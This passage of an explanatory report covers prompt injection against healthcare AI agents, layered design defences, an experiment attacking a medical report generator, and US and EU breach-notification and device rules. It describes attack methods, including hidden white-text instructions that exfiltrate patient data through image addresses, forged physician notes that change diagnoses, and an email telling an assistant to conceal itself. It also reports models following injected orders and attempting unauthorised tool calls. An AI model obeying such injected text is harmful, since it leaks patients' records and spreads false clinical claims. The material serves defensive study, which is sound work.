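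A model's resistance to injection also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A hospital whose agent clicks through the screens of a record system should ask for results from tests on graphical screens.

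OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests measure whether injected instructions can redirect an agent. The false sentence about the woman's penicillin allergy does not redirect the agent, so a score of 99.79% does not measure how a model would handle it.

A simple formula separates what training can improve from what design can improve:

expected harm = hostile documents × failure rate × harm per success

Training makes injection attacks succeed less often, while design mainly limits the harm a successful attack can do. Such an attack might corrupt one patient's summary or, in HiddenLayer's account of the medical scribe, help an attacker reach millions of patients' transcripts.

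### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Goh and colleagues recommend several independent layers of security, so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. The layers also need to be in different parts of the system. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control in one part of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming letters will not detect a false note already in the agent's memory.

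Giving an agent access to only one patient's record at a time limits theft. Ordinary software opens the record for the task, and any search for another patient fails, however the model came to attempt it. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician at the security company Imprivata, suggests that an agent's credentials should also cover a single task and expire after a set time, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*. The cost is that the agent can no longer answer questions about groups, such as which patients take a recalled drug. Limits of this kind also protect only the agents that a hospital knows about. In Imprivata's survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 28% said their organisations already used agents in production, and 72% said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. (Imprivata sells products that control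 access.)

Developers can also separate the component that reads untrusted text from the one that can act. The reading component has no tools and passes on only a completed form, with fields for the sender, medicines and requests. This limits unauthorised actions, because the form has no field for an order to delete a file and the reading component cannot delete anything. The design works best when the fields accept only dates, codes and numbers, since a free-text box could pass the order to the component that acts. But some of what doctors write does not fit in a form, so a specialist's doubt about a diagnosis might be lost or recorded as a firm diagnosis.

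Blocking outbound links and pictures closes the route that EchoLeak used to take data from Copilot, but also stops the agent from sending a patient a link to a leaflet or a map of the clinic. Allowing a list of approved websites restores some of that convenience, with some risk, because EchoLeak got past such a list.

Fixed checks on medicines limit dangerous advice. Ordinary code compares each drug and dose with a table of permitted values and with the patient's recorded allergies, much as the Utah pilot restricts renewals to a list of drugs. The code makes no exceptions, so an invented guideline cannot override it, but it will also block some correct prescriptions, such as a high opioid dose for a patient who has taken the drug for years. It will also approve a permitted drug at a normal dose that is wrong for the patient.

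Labeling each statement with its source makes it harder for a false claim to gain authority as it moves between documents. If Doctronic's stored note had marked the OxyContin dose as typed by the user, the physician would have had a reason to question it. The software should attach the labels, because a model that rewrites a passage may drop them. Labels make a summary longer and harder to scan. They also don't show whether a claim is true, though checking judgments against the patient's findings can help determine that.

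Requiring human approval limits actions that are hard to undo. Goh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts discharge instructions and prepares changes to a patient's medicines, but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or makes a referral. Approval takes staff time, and people who approve hundreds of routine drafts may stop reading them closely. In experiments, doctors also gave up correct answers after wrong AI advice, which is another reason not to make approval the only safeguard.

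### A letter-reading agent before and after

Suppose the woman develops a wound infection after her hip operation. The hospital writes to her family doctor's practice and asks it to arrange antibiotics. The practice uses an agent that reads incoming letters and drafts replies to patients.

Somebody has tampered with this letter too, adding a visible sentence that falsely states that tests have ruled out her penicillin allergy. They also added an instruction, in white text on the white page, for the agent to collect other patients' details and put them in the web address of a picture. In both versions below, the model that reads the letter treats the false sentence as true and tries to follow the instruction.

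| Stage | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the record | The agent can search every patient's record. | Software matches the letter to the woman and opens only her record, until the task ends. |
| Reading the letter | The model that reads the letter also has the tools, so it collects other patients' details. | A reader without tools fills in a form. It has no way to look up other patients. |
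| Drafting the reply | The agent adds a picture with the stolen details in its address. | A second model drafts the reply from the form and the woman's record. |
| Displaying the draft | The practice's screen loads the picture, and the details leak. | The software shows plain text, without pictures or links. |
| Checking medicines | Nothing checks the draft, which tells her to collect amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. | Code finds the allergy in her record and stops the draft. |
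| Sending | The agent emails the reply. | A nurse sees that the claim about the allergy comes only from the letter, and phones the hospital. |

Several separate safeguards now block the theft, so one can fail without exposing anyone's records. Only two checks could catch the false claim about the allergy, and both rely on the practice's own record. If a member of staff had already copied the claim into that record, the code would find no allergy and the nurse would see no conflict.

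Other falsehoods, such as a wrong date for a follow-up appointment, would not conflict with anything in the record. The first stage also relies on text that an attacker may have written, so a letter with another patient's name and date of birth would open the wrong record. The software could keep the damage small by sending replies only to the address already on file for that patient.

The main drawback of nurse approval is the time it takes. If the practice receives 200 letters a day and the nurse spends one minute on each draft, approval will take more than three hours a day. The practice could let the agent send simple appointment reminders without approval so the nurse can focus on drafts that mention a medicine.

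### A medical report generator, rebuilt and attacked

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested similar controls on a working application that writes medical reports, including for Covid-19 cases. The patient records were synthetic and the X-rays came from a research dataset.

In the original version, a single agent had every tool. All requests shared one conversation, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. The application also built its prompts from copies of the data held on the user's side, where the user could alter them before they reached the server.

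Kearns divided the work among four agents. A router chooses which agents and tools a report needs, without seeing patient data. A search agent fetches the patient's details, and an X-ray agent looks up similar images and runs Covid-Net, an image classifier that produces a probability of Covid-19 and writes no text. A fourth agent writes the report. Several controls surround them:

- the server builds the prompts, and users cannot edit them;
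- each agent has a fixed list of tools, and the software blocks any other call;
- a detector compares incoming requests with known injection phrases;
- each agent handles one request and keeps no conversation history;
- a final check looks for unauthorised tool calls.

The attacks used three routes, with 20 scenarios for each. Kearns wrote the injected text into the free-text fields of a patient's visit, added it to notes attached to the X-rays the system retrieves, or altered the user's request on its way to the server. Each scenario ran once on each of five small, low-cost models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. An attack counted as successful if the output changed in the direction the attacker intended.

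Altered requests succeeded 59% of the time against the original version. The new version never uses that part of the request, so Kearns did not run those attacks against it. Attacks through retrieved notes fell from 31% to 10%, and attacks through text fields fell from 42% to 25%. Sorting these two groups by goal shows a much sharper contrast:

| Attacker's goal | Original version | Redesigned version |
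|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved notes | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Make the agent use a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Seven of these attacks revealed patient records in the original version, and none did in the new one. In six trials, the model still tried to make the injected tool call but the fixed list blocked it, which is the study's clearest evidence that a limit can work even when the model follows injected instructions.

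The controls gave almost no protection against a false diagnosis in a text field. Two scenarios that imitated a physician's note with a specific probability of Covid-19 worked on every model in both versions. The report-writing agent is meant to use physicians' notes, so it needs no extra tool or record to repeat a false one. The detector rejected only 2 of the 20 text-field scenarios, both crude commands to override earlier instructions.

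The share of reports that met all of Kearns's accuracy criteria rose from 72.5% to 86.5% after the redesign, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. Ordinary reports took 7 to 22 seconds longer and cost 5% to 20% more. Covid-19 reports took up to 72 seconds longer.

These gains are partly due to the weakness of the original version, since a single agent with server-built prompts and separate conversations might have achieved many of them. Kearns tested the controls together, and for 31 of the 43 attacks that stopped working, it is impossible to say which control was responsible. Kearns was also the only scorer, knew which version had produced each result, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Some scoring errors would not erase the large difference between the results for tool use and false diagnoses, but they could change the exact rates.

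Kearns proposes fixing the false diagnoses by having the software copy Covid-Net's result into the report after the model has finished, so that injected text could not change it. The software would also flag any sentence that contradicted the result. Nobody had tested this when the paper appeared. The fix would protect a value that comes from a separate tool, but many clinical judgments do not come from one.

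### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a general-purpose design from 2025, takes the separation of reading and acting further. It derives the agent's sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so nothing the agent reads later can change that sequence. It also attaches permissions to each piece of data and blocks any step that would send the data somewhere its permissions do not allow.

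The plan for the practice's agent might be to read the letter, extract the requests, draft a reply and save it for the nurse. The letter can supply the name of an antibiotic, but it cannot add a step that searches for other patients. If a plan combined two patients' data for a legitimate reason, the permissions could still prevent that data from leaving the practice.

According to Kearns's summary, CaMeL solved most tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a benchmark of general office-style tasks for agents, but lost some usefulness. This guarantee is stronger than a high score against a set of attacks because it does not depend on the attacker's wording. However, it covers the agent's actions and the movement of data, not whether the data is true, so the false sentence about penicillin would still reach the draft through permitted steps.

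Designs like CaMeL have rarely been tested in clinical applications, according to Kearns. Such a test would need to measure lost usefulness especially carefully, because medical work often depends on what a document contains. A letter may show that the patient needs an urgent blood test, and a plan fixed in advance might have no step for ordering one.

### Whether better training could replace the limits

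The best argument for relying on training is how quickly it has reduced failures. OpenAI's published failure rate on its indirect prompt injection test fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August to 0.21% for Astra in September. Limits on what an agent can do make it less useful even on the many days when nobody attacks it, whereas OpenAI designs its training to preserve the model's ability to do legitimate work.

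One of OpenAI's other tests also suggests that some safeguards matter less as models improve. OpenAI gave agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then counted unintended outcomes such as data leaks and unauthorised payments. Adding a policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). However, the policy was an instruction to the model, so it worked only if the model obeyed, whereas a limit in the surrounding software does not depend on the model's obedience.

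David C's comparison with SQL injection supports the other side of the dispute, because training does not make a language model separate commands from data as firmly as a database does. A low average failure rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep looking for the attacks that succeed. Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks have generally done much worse against attackers who can study the defences and revise their text.

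OpenAI also combines training with other safeguards. In December 2025, it gave its Atlas browser agent a newly trained model and strengthened the safeguards around it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) covers the company's comparison of injection to social engineering, which supports using both. Employers teach staff to recognise fraud, but they also limit how much money one person can transfer.

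For preventing leaks and unauthorised actions, the evidence favours limiting what the AI can do over training it to resist injected text. Limits worked in Kearns's experiment even when small models followed the injected order, and a hospital can inspect them without knowing how a model was trained. Training is still useful as a second defence, but how much it protects a hospital depends on the model. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate on OpenAI's indirect prompt injection test was nearly 14 times Astra's.

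Access limits do little to stop false clinical claims, as the 22 successful attacks out of 30 show. Models with better medical judgment might reject more of these claims, but developers' published injection scores do not measure this. A hospital would have to test a model with its own false notes, and with true ones to see how much good advice the model rejects.

Neither side has much evidence about slow attacks, in which a system stores a false statement in one session and uses it weeks later. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Mindgard's test of Doctronic's stored note shows that such an attack can work on a medical chatbot, but there are no comparable figures for how often it would succeed or how well different defences would stop it.

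## When a data leak becomes a reportable privacy breach

Access limits make a leak smaller but don't rule one out. When a leak happens, the organisation that held the data must work out whom to tell and how soon. In the United States, that depends mostly on the type of organisation. One law covers a summary of a patient's illness on a hospital's server and another covers it in an app the patient chose, while European law treats both cases in much the same way.

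In a hypothetical incident, an AI assistant follows instructions hidden in a document and sends 600 patients' summaries to an outsider. Each summary gives the patient's name, diagnoses and current medicines. Somebody notices the leak at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027.

### A hospital's assistant

Suppose first that the assistant belongs to a US hospital and the hidden text came in a referral letter. The main law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and any doctor, clinic or hospital that sends claims electronically, which nearly all do. It also covers their "business associates", the outside companies that handle patient data for them. The assistant's vendor is a business associate, and the company running the language model usually is too if the vendor sends it patients' records.

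The hospital needs a written contract before it hands over any records. The contract must require the vendor to use the data only as the contract allows, protect the data, report security incidents and breaches to the hospital, and hold its subcontractors to the same terms.

HIPAA's Security Rule also requires both the hospital and the vendor to carry out a risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the dangers to the electronic patient data they hold. They must then reduce those risks to a reasonable level. For this assistant, a useful analysis would list who can put text in front of the model, which records it can open, and every way data can leave. If one letter could release 600 summaries, somebody probably paid too little attention to which records the model could open.

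### Whether the leak counts as a breach

The US health department, HHS, enforces HIPAA. According to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, any use or disclosure of patient data that the privacy rules do not permit is presumed to be a breach. The hospital can escape that presumption only by showing a low probability that the data was compromised, based on at least four factors:

| Factor | The 600 summaries |
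|---|---|
| How sensitive the data is and how easily it identifies people | Names beside diagnoses and medicines |
| Who received it | An attacker with no duty of confidentiality |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | The hospital's logs show the data leaving |
| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | It can block the address but cannot get the data back |

If a firewall had stopped every outgoing message, the third factor would give the hospital its strongest case against notification. The hospital could document that the outsider received nothing, and it could then notify nobody.

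There are also three exceptions: when a staff member opens a record in good faith while doing their job, when one authorised colleague accidentally discloses information to another, and when the recipient could not have kept the information. None of them applies when an outsider has a copy of the information.

Encrypting its database would not exempt the hospital from the duty to notify here. The duty applies only to data that an unauthorised person could read, but the assistant works with decrypted records and sent out readable text.

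The hospital must therefore write to each patient without unreasonable delay, and by April 30 at the latest, 60 days after it discovered the breach. Because the breach involves at least 500 people, the hospital must also tell HHS within that time. It could report a smaller breach to HHS annually.

Notice to the media is required only if a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* repeats an official example that matches this incident, with 200 patients each in Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. That hospital would have to notify the patients and HHS, but not the media.

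If the vendor discovers the breach first, it has up to 60 days to tell the hospital. The hospital then normally has up to 60 days to notify patients. If the vendor discovered the breach on March 1 and both took the maximum, patients might not hear until June 29, and both would have to justify the delay. If the vendor legally acts as the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the vendor discovers the breach. A hospital can also set a much shorter deadline for the vendor in the contract.

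The deadline for reporting a breach is counted from the day the organisation would have noticed it with reasonable diligence, even if nobody did. This matters for attacks like EchoLeak, in which the hostile email included an instruction to the assistant not to mention it.

### The same leak from a consumer app

If the 600 people had instead chosen an app themselves and linked their records to it, HIPAA usually wouldn't apply, because the developer is not a provider or insurer and is not working for one. If a hospital hired the same developer to run the app for its patients, HIPAA would apply to that work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, notes that a company doing both may have to follow HIPAA's breach rules as well as those the FTC enforces for consumer products.

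More records will probably move into such apps. In November 2026, HHS issued a final rule that sets a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records and makes transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Paula Stannard, who runs the HHS office responsible for HIPAA, is "convinced" that the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). However, a record generally loses HIPAA's protection once it reaches an app that the patient chose independently.

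The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies instead. It covers electronic health records that can draw information from more than one source and that the individual mainly controls. A fitness app qualifies if users type in their weight and can sync a watch, even if some never sync one. A chatbot that combines data from a hospital portal and a phone seems to qualify as well. A chatbot that only answers typed health questions is a harder case.

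The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), which amended the 2009 original, makes clear that a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosures. The agency's first two cases under the rule were against the drug discount service GoodRx and the ovulation app Premom, which had shared users' data themselves. After a prompt injection, a developer therefore could not avoid the rule by arguing that its own assistant, rather than an intruder, sent the summaries.

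The developer would have a weak defence if it argued instead that users authorised the transfer by switching on a setting that lets the assistant act without asking. Under the FTC's commentary, sharing is authorised only if it is consistent with the company's disclosures and with what people reasonably expect, and few people expect an assistant to send their diagnoses to a stranger.

The deadlines are similar to HIPAA's. Developers have 60 days to notify users and, if the breach affects 500 or more people, the FTC. They must also notify the media if it affects 500 or more residents of a state, whereas HIPAA requires this only for more than 500. The letter to users must name or describe whoever acquired the data, which may be difficult if the developer knows only a web address. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

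It could be hard to decide whether the leak is one breach or 600. Consumer assistants normally read one user's records at a time, so the 600 summaries would probably leak in 600 separate conversations, after each assistant had read the same web page. If the developer counted them as one breach, it would have to notify the FTC when it notified the users. If it counted 600 breaches of one person each, it could wait until the following year to notify the FTC and might never have to notify the press. The shared web page is a strong reason to count them as one breach.

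The FTC's amended breach notification rule remains in force and covers many health apps. The headline of *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (Johnson, September 2026) could suggest that the duty to notify has ended, but the article describes the withdrawal of a 2021 policy statement that applied the rule to health apps. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason that later rulemaking had superseded the statement.

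State laws can add duties. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires companies to get consent before collecting or sharing consumer health data beyond what a requested service needs. It also requires reasonable security and lets residents sue. Some states also set shorter deadlines. Washington generally gives companies 30 days to notify residents of a breach, as California has since January 2026. California gives licensed hospitals 15 business days.

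### The same leak in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in much the same way whether the 600 people were a hospital's patients or an app's users. Article 9 puts health data in a special category that organisations may use only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost, and lists regular testing among the suitable measures.

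The deadline is much shorter than in the United States. The organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In the invented incident, that means 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, eight weeks before the US limit. The first report can be incomplete. If the risk is high, as it is here, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

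| Who must hear | US hospital (HIPAA) | US consumer app (FTC rule) | Hospital or app in the EU (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Within 60 days | Within 60 days | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| Regulator | Within 60 days for 500 people or more; otherwise annually | Within 60 days for 500 people or more; otherwise annually | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely |
| Media | Within 60 days, if more than 500 residents of one state | Within 60 days, if at least 500 residents of one state | No general duty |
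| Vendor's customer | Within 60 days | Within 60 days | Without undue delay |

The 60-day limits are maximums, and both US rules forbid unreasonable delay within them.

The GDPR also defines a breach more broadly, in a way that matters for injection. Its definition includes the unlawful alteration of personal data. If the false sentence about the woman's penicillin allergy replaced the correct entry in her record, a European hospital might have to report a breach even though no data had left the building. The US notification rules probably would not apply, because nobody had wrongly obtained or disclosed her information. (Rules on the safety of medical devices might.)

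According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Commission has proposed extending the EU's reporting deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches. TrustArc, a privacy software company, explains that organisations would have to notify the authority only when the risk is high, which is the current threshold for telling individuals.

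None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make "very little difference for most companies", since first reports will still lack detail. The higher threshold could matter more for prompt injection. The 600 summaries would clearly pass it, but a falsified allergy that a nurse corrected the same morning might not. The authority would then lose an early sign of such attacks.

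The United States may add a faster deadline of its own. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours once a final rule takes effect. That rule went to the White House for review on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule's scope is still undecided, so hospitals don't yet know whether it will cover them.

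### Whether the law requires protection against injection

HiddenLayer wrote that none of the certifications held by the medical scribe's vendor requires protection against prompt injection. Privacy law may still require it, although neither HIPAA's Security Rule, which dates from 2003, nor the GDPR, from 2016, mentions prompt injection. Both predate the term by years.

But the Security Rule requires protection against any "reasonably anticipated" threat, not just those on a list. By late 2026, a hospital would struggle to argue that it couldn't reasonably anticipate prompt injection. NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both described it, and Microsoft has fixed several such flaws in an assistant that hospitals use. Trade articles for hospital security chiefs also discuss it, including *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Bevil, 2026), written by an executive at a data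 protection company.

HHS came close to addressing the question in January 2025, when it proposed a major revision of the Security Rule. The explanatory text says that a hospital's risk analysis should cover its AI tools, including what patient data a tool can access and who receives its output. An analysis that covered both points accurately would have exposed the weakness in the invented hospital's assistant.

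HHS had projected final action on its revision of the HIPAA Security Rule for May 2026, but in July 2026 the government's regulatory agenda listed it as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill, another law firm, notes in *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) that such dates are estimates and that the existing rule still applies.

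Record-system vendors also object that the proposal would tie encryption and passwords to outside standards without identifying them (EHR Association, *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”*, 2026). Similarly, the existing rule is broad enough to cover prompt injection but gives a hospital little idea of which defences would satisfy a regulator.

Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, is a partial precedent for prompt injection. The Security Rule does not name ransomware, yet in June HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. The comparison is imperfect because the rule does mention malicious software, which includes ransomware but not a sentence injected into a referral letter.

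It is harder to settle how much protection is enough, since no known measure stops every injection. In 2021, a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million HIPAA penalty against the Texas cancer centre M.D. Anderson over three unencrypted devices, one stolen and two lost. The court held that the rule required an encryption mechanism, but not a perfect one. By the same reasoning, a hospital that had limited its assistant's access might avoid a penalty even if some data leaked.

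The court also held that "disclosing" data requires an affirmative act, and that losing a device is not one. That reasoning would probably help the hypothetical hospital less, because its own assistant sent the summaries.

These disputes concern penalties. The duty to notify does not depend on fault, so a hospital with excellent defences would still have to write to all 600 patients.

For the consumer app, the Health Breach Notification Rule applies only after a leak. The duty to prevent one comes mainly from the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, and from state law. Courts have differed over how specific the FTC must be. In 2015, one appeals court let it pursue the hotel group Wyndham over weak data security, rejecting the company's argument that it had no fair notice of the standard. In 2018, another threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it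 required reasonable security without defining it.

Proving that a company broke a promise is easier than proving that its security was inadequate. In July 2026, the FTC, California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers over its billing and data sharing (PYMNTS, *FTC Lawsuit Signals Regulatory Linkage of Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A developer that advertised its assistant as immune to prompt injection would risk a similar claim.

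The GDPR gives a regulator the most direct argument, because it requires security appropriate to the risk and to current technology. An organisation must also assess the risks in writing before it uses health data on a large scale. For an assistant that reads letters, an assessment that ignored letters containing malicious instructions would be hard to defend.

These laws therefore do require some defence against injection, but none of the enforcement cases described here involved injection, so it is uncertain how a regulator or court would judge a particular defence.

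### Confirmed thefts

As of early December 2026, no confirmed theft of patient data by prompt injection seems to have made the news. Recent AI-related privacy incidents at US hospitals had more ordinary causes. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). Weill Cornell Medicine reported that patient information had been improperly used in radiology AI research (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*).

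This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A hospital that discovers a leak may never learn how the data left, and public records may not show it either. HHS publishes a list of breaches affecting 500 or more people, but it sorts them into broad types such as hacking and unauthorised disclosure, with no type for injection. Smaller breaches do not appear on that list.

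## When unsafe AI advice becomes a medical device or liability problem

The false sentence about the woman's penicillin allergy may not break any US privacy rule, but it could lead a surgeon to give her a drug that causes a fatal reaction. Device law sets out what a company must do before and after it sells medical software, and liability law determines who pays if a patient is injured. In the United States, much of the software that reads letters and records falls outside the device rules.

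### Which software counts as a medical device in the United States

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Since 2016 there has been an exception for some clinical decision support, meaning software that offers information or recommendations for a medical decision. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets that exception. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

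1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

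The clinic's app, which summarises referral letters for surgeons, could meet all four. FDA's examples of software outside the device rules include patient summaries and warnings that a drug conflicts with a recorded allergy. The app that passed on the false sentence and the allergy check that might have caught it could therefore both fall outside device regulation.

FDA loosened its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions the law did not support. FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.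 One example is software that suggests a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider.

Small changes can bring an exempt product under medical device rules. Software that summarises a radiologist's written findings can be exempt, but it becomes a device if it analyses the scan itself. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, partly because a clinician has too little time to check the reasoning behind it.

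Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third criterion, so a symptom checker for the public is normally a device. However, under a separate policy on medical apps, FDA does not enforce its device rules against many low-risk apps, including those that use a symptom checklist to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. A symptom checker can therefore legally be a device without FDA reviewing it.

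A general chatbot is the hardest case, because its maker can say it has no medical purpose while millions of people use it for one. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement supports a company's position, but regulators can also look at how the company advertises the product and what the product does.

Some companies may prefer to call their product a wellness tool. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for purposes such as sleep, fitness and stress. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* divides wellness software into two groups. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device. Software that links healthy habits to a chronic disease, such as diabetes, may be a device, but FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for it. Software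 that gives guidance on treatment fits neither group, so a chatbot that discusses drug doses would be unlikely to qualify as a wellness tool.

| Product | Likely position under US device law |
|---|---|
| Letter summaries or treatment suggestions for clinicians | Outside the rules if it meets all four criteria |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | A device |
| Symptom checker for patients | A device, though FDA may not enforce the rules if the risk is low |
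| General chatbot | Depends on what its maker claims and what the product does |
| Sleep or fitness coach | Not a device, or a device that FDA leaves alone |

Injected text does not change a product's category, because the criteria concern what the maker intends the product to do. A tool built to use genuine guidelines stays in the same category even if someone plants a false one in the hospital's collection and the tool retrieves it.

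The fourth criterion assumes that a professional who can check the basis for advice will catch bad advice. FDA warns that automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, can undermine this, and it recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. But a forged guideline gives the doctor a basis to check that supports the wrong answer. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. The exception therefore relies on human review even when a forged source can weaken that review.

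### What US law asks of software that is a device

Makers of connected devices have specific cybersecurity duties under section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. These have applied since March 2023 to anyone who seeks FDA's permission to sell a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA counts even a USB port as a way to connect. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires the maker to:

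- submit a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure;
- release regular updates for known weaknesses, and release fixes for the most dangerous ones as soon as possible;
- list the software components in the product, including those from other companies.

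A working disclosure procedure would spare researchers the trouble Mindgard had in reporting its findings to Doctronic.

The law does not specify how makers should test for manipulated inputs. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives more detailed but nonbinding recommendations. It asks makers for evidence from tests with deliberate misuse and with malformed or unexpected inputs. Makers should also test whether several weaknesses can be chained, which is how HiddenLayer says an attacker could use a letter to reach a medical scribe's passwords. Penetration testers, who try to break into the product, should report their methods and how independent they are of its developers. FDA suggests repeating security tests after release, for example every year.

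A maker could run all these tests and still miss the false sentence about penicillin, because it is neither malformed nor unexpected. To catch it, testers would have to include plausible clinical falsehoods, which takes medical knowledge as well as security skills.

FDA also says devices should verify that information came from a trusted source and that nobody altered it on the way, which would help more in this case. If the family doctor's system had digitally signed the referral letter, the clinic's software could have detected the sentence someone added later. A signature would not help if the false statement was already in the letter when the doctor signed it, and patients often upload scans and photographs that carry no signature.

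The FDA also wants makers to explain how they would respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. For example, an attacker could plant a false guideline among the documents an AI retrieves.

Language models are harder to fix with updates. A maker can close a particular route for stolen data, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, but no update makes a model ignore every injected instruction. Replacing the model can also greatly change the product's resistance to injection, as the gap between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows. Yet FDA gives "a change to an algorithm" as an example of a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided that the product's architecture, software structure and connections stay the same. A maker might read that as covering a new language model, but repeating the injection tests whenever the model changes would be safer.

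FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices deals more directly with attacks on models. It describes threats such as data poisoning and model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to make the model give a wrong answer. An injected clinical claim resembles model evasion. FDA asks device makers to address such threats in their applications to the agency, but the draft created no legal duty to do so.

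Once a device is on sale, its maker must generally report to FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The maker must also report a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again, so a near miss caused by injected text could qualify. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. These requirements don't apply to software that isn't a device, and FDA does not intend to enforce them for low-risk wellness products.

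### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker gives it a medical purpose, whether a patient or a doctor uses it. The regulation has no equivalent of the American four-part exception. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment must usually be assessed by an independent body before sale. Makers must set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death.

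Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes close to describing prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses. Their makers must take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That phrase seems broad enough to cover both false clinical claims and hidden commands. It is less clear whether the article covers a patient who types an injection into an app they are entitled to use, because that patient may not count as an unauthorised third party.

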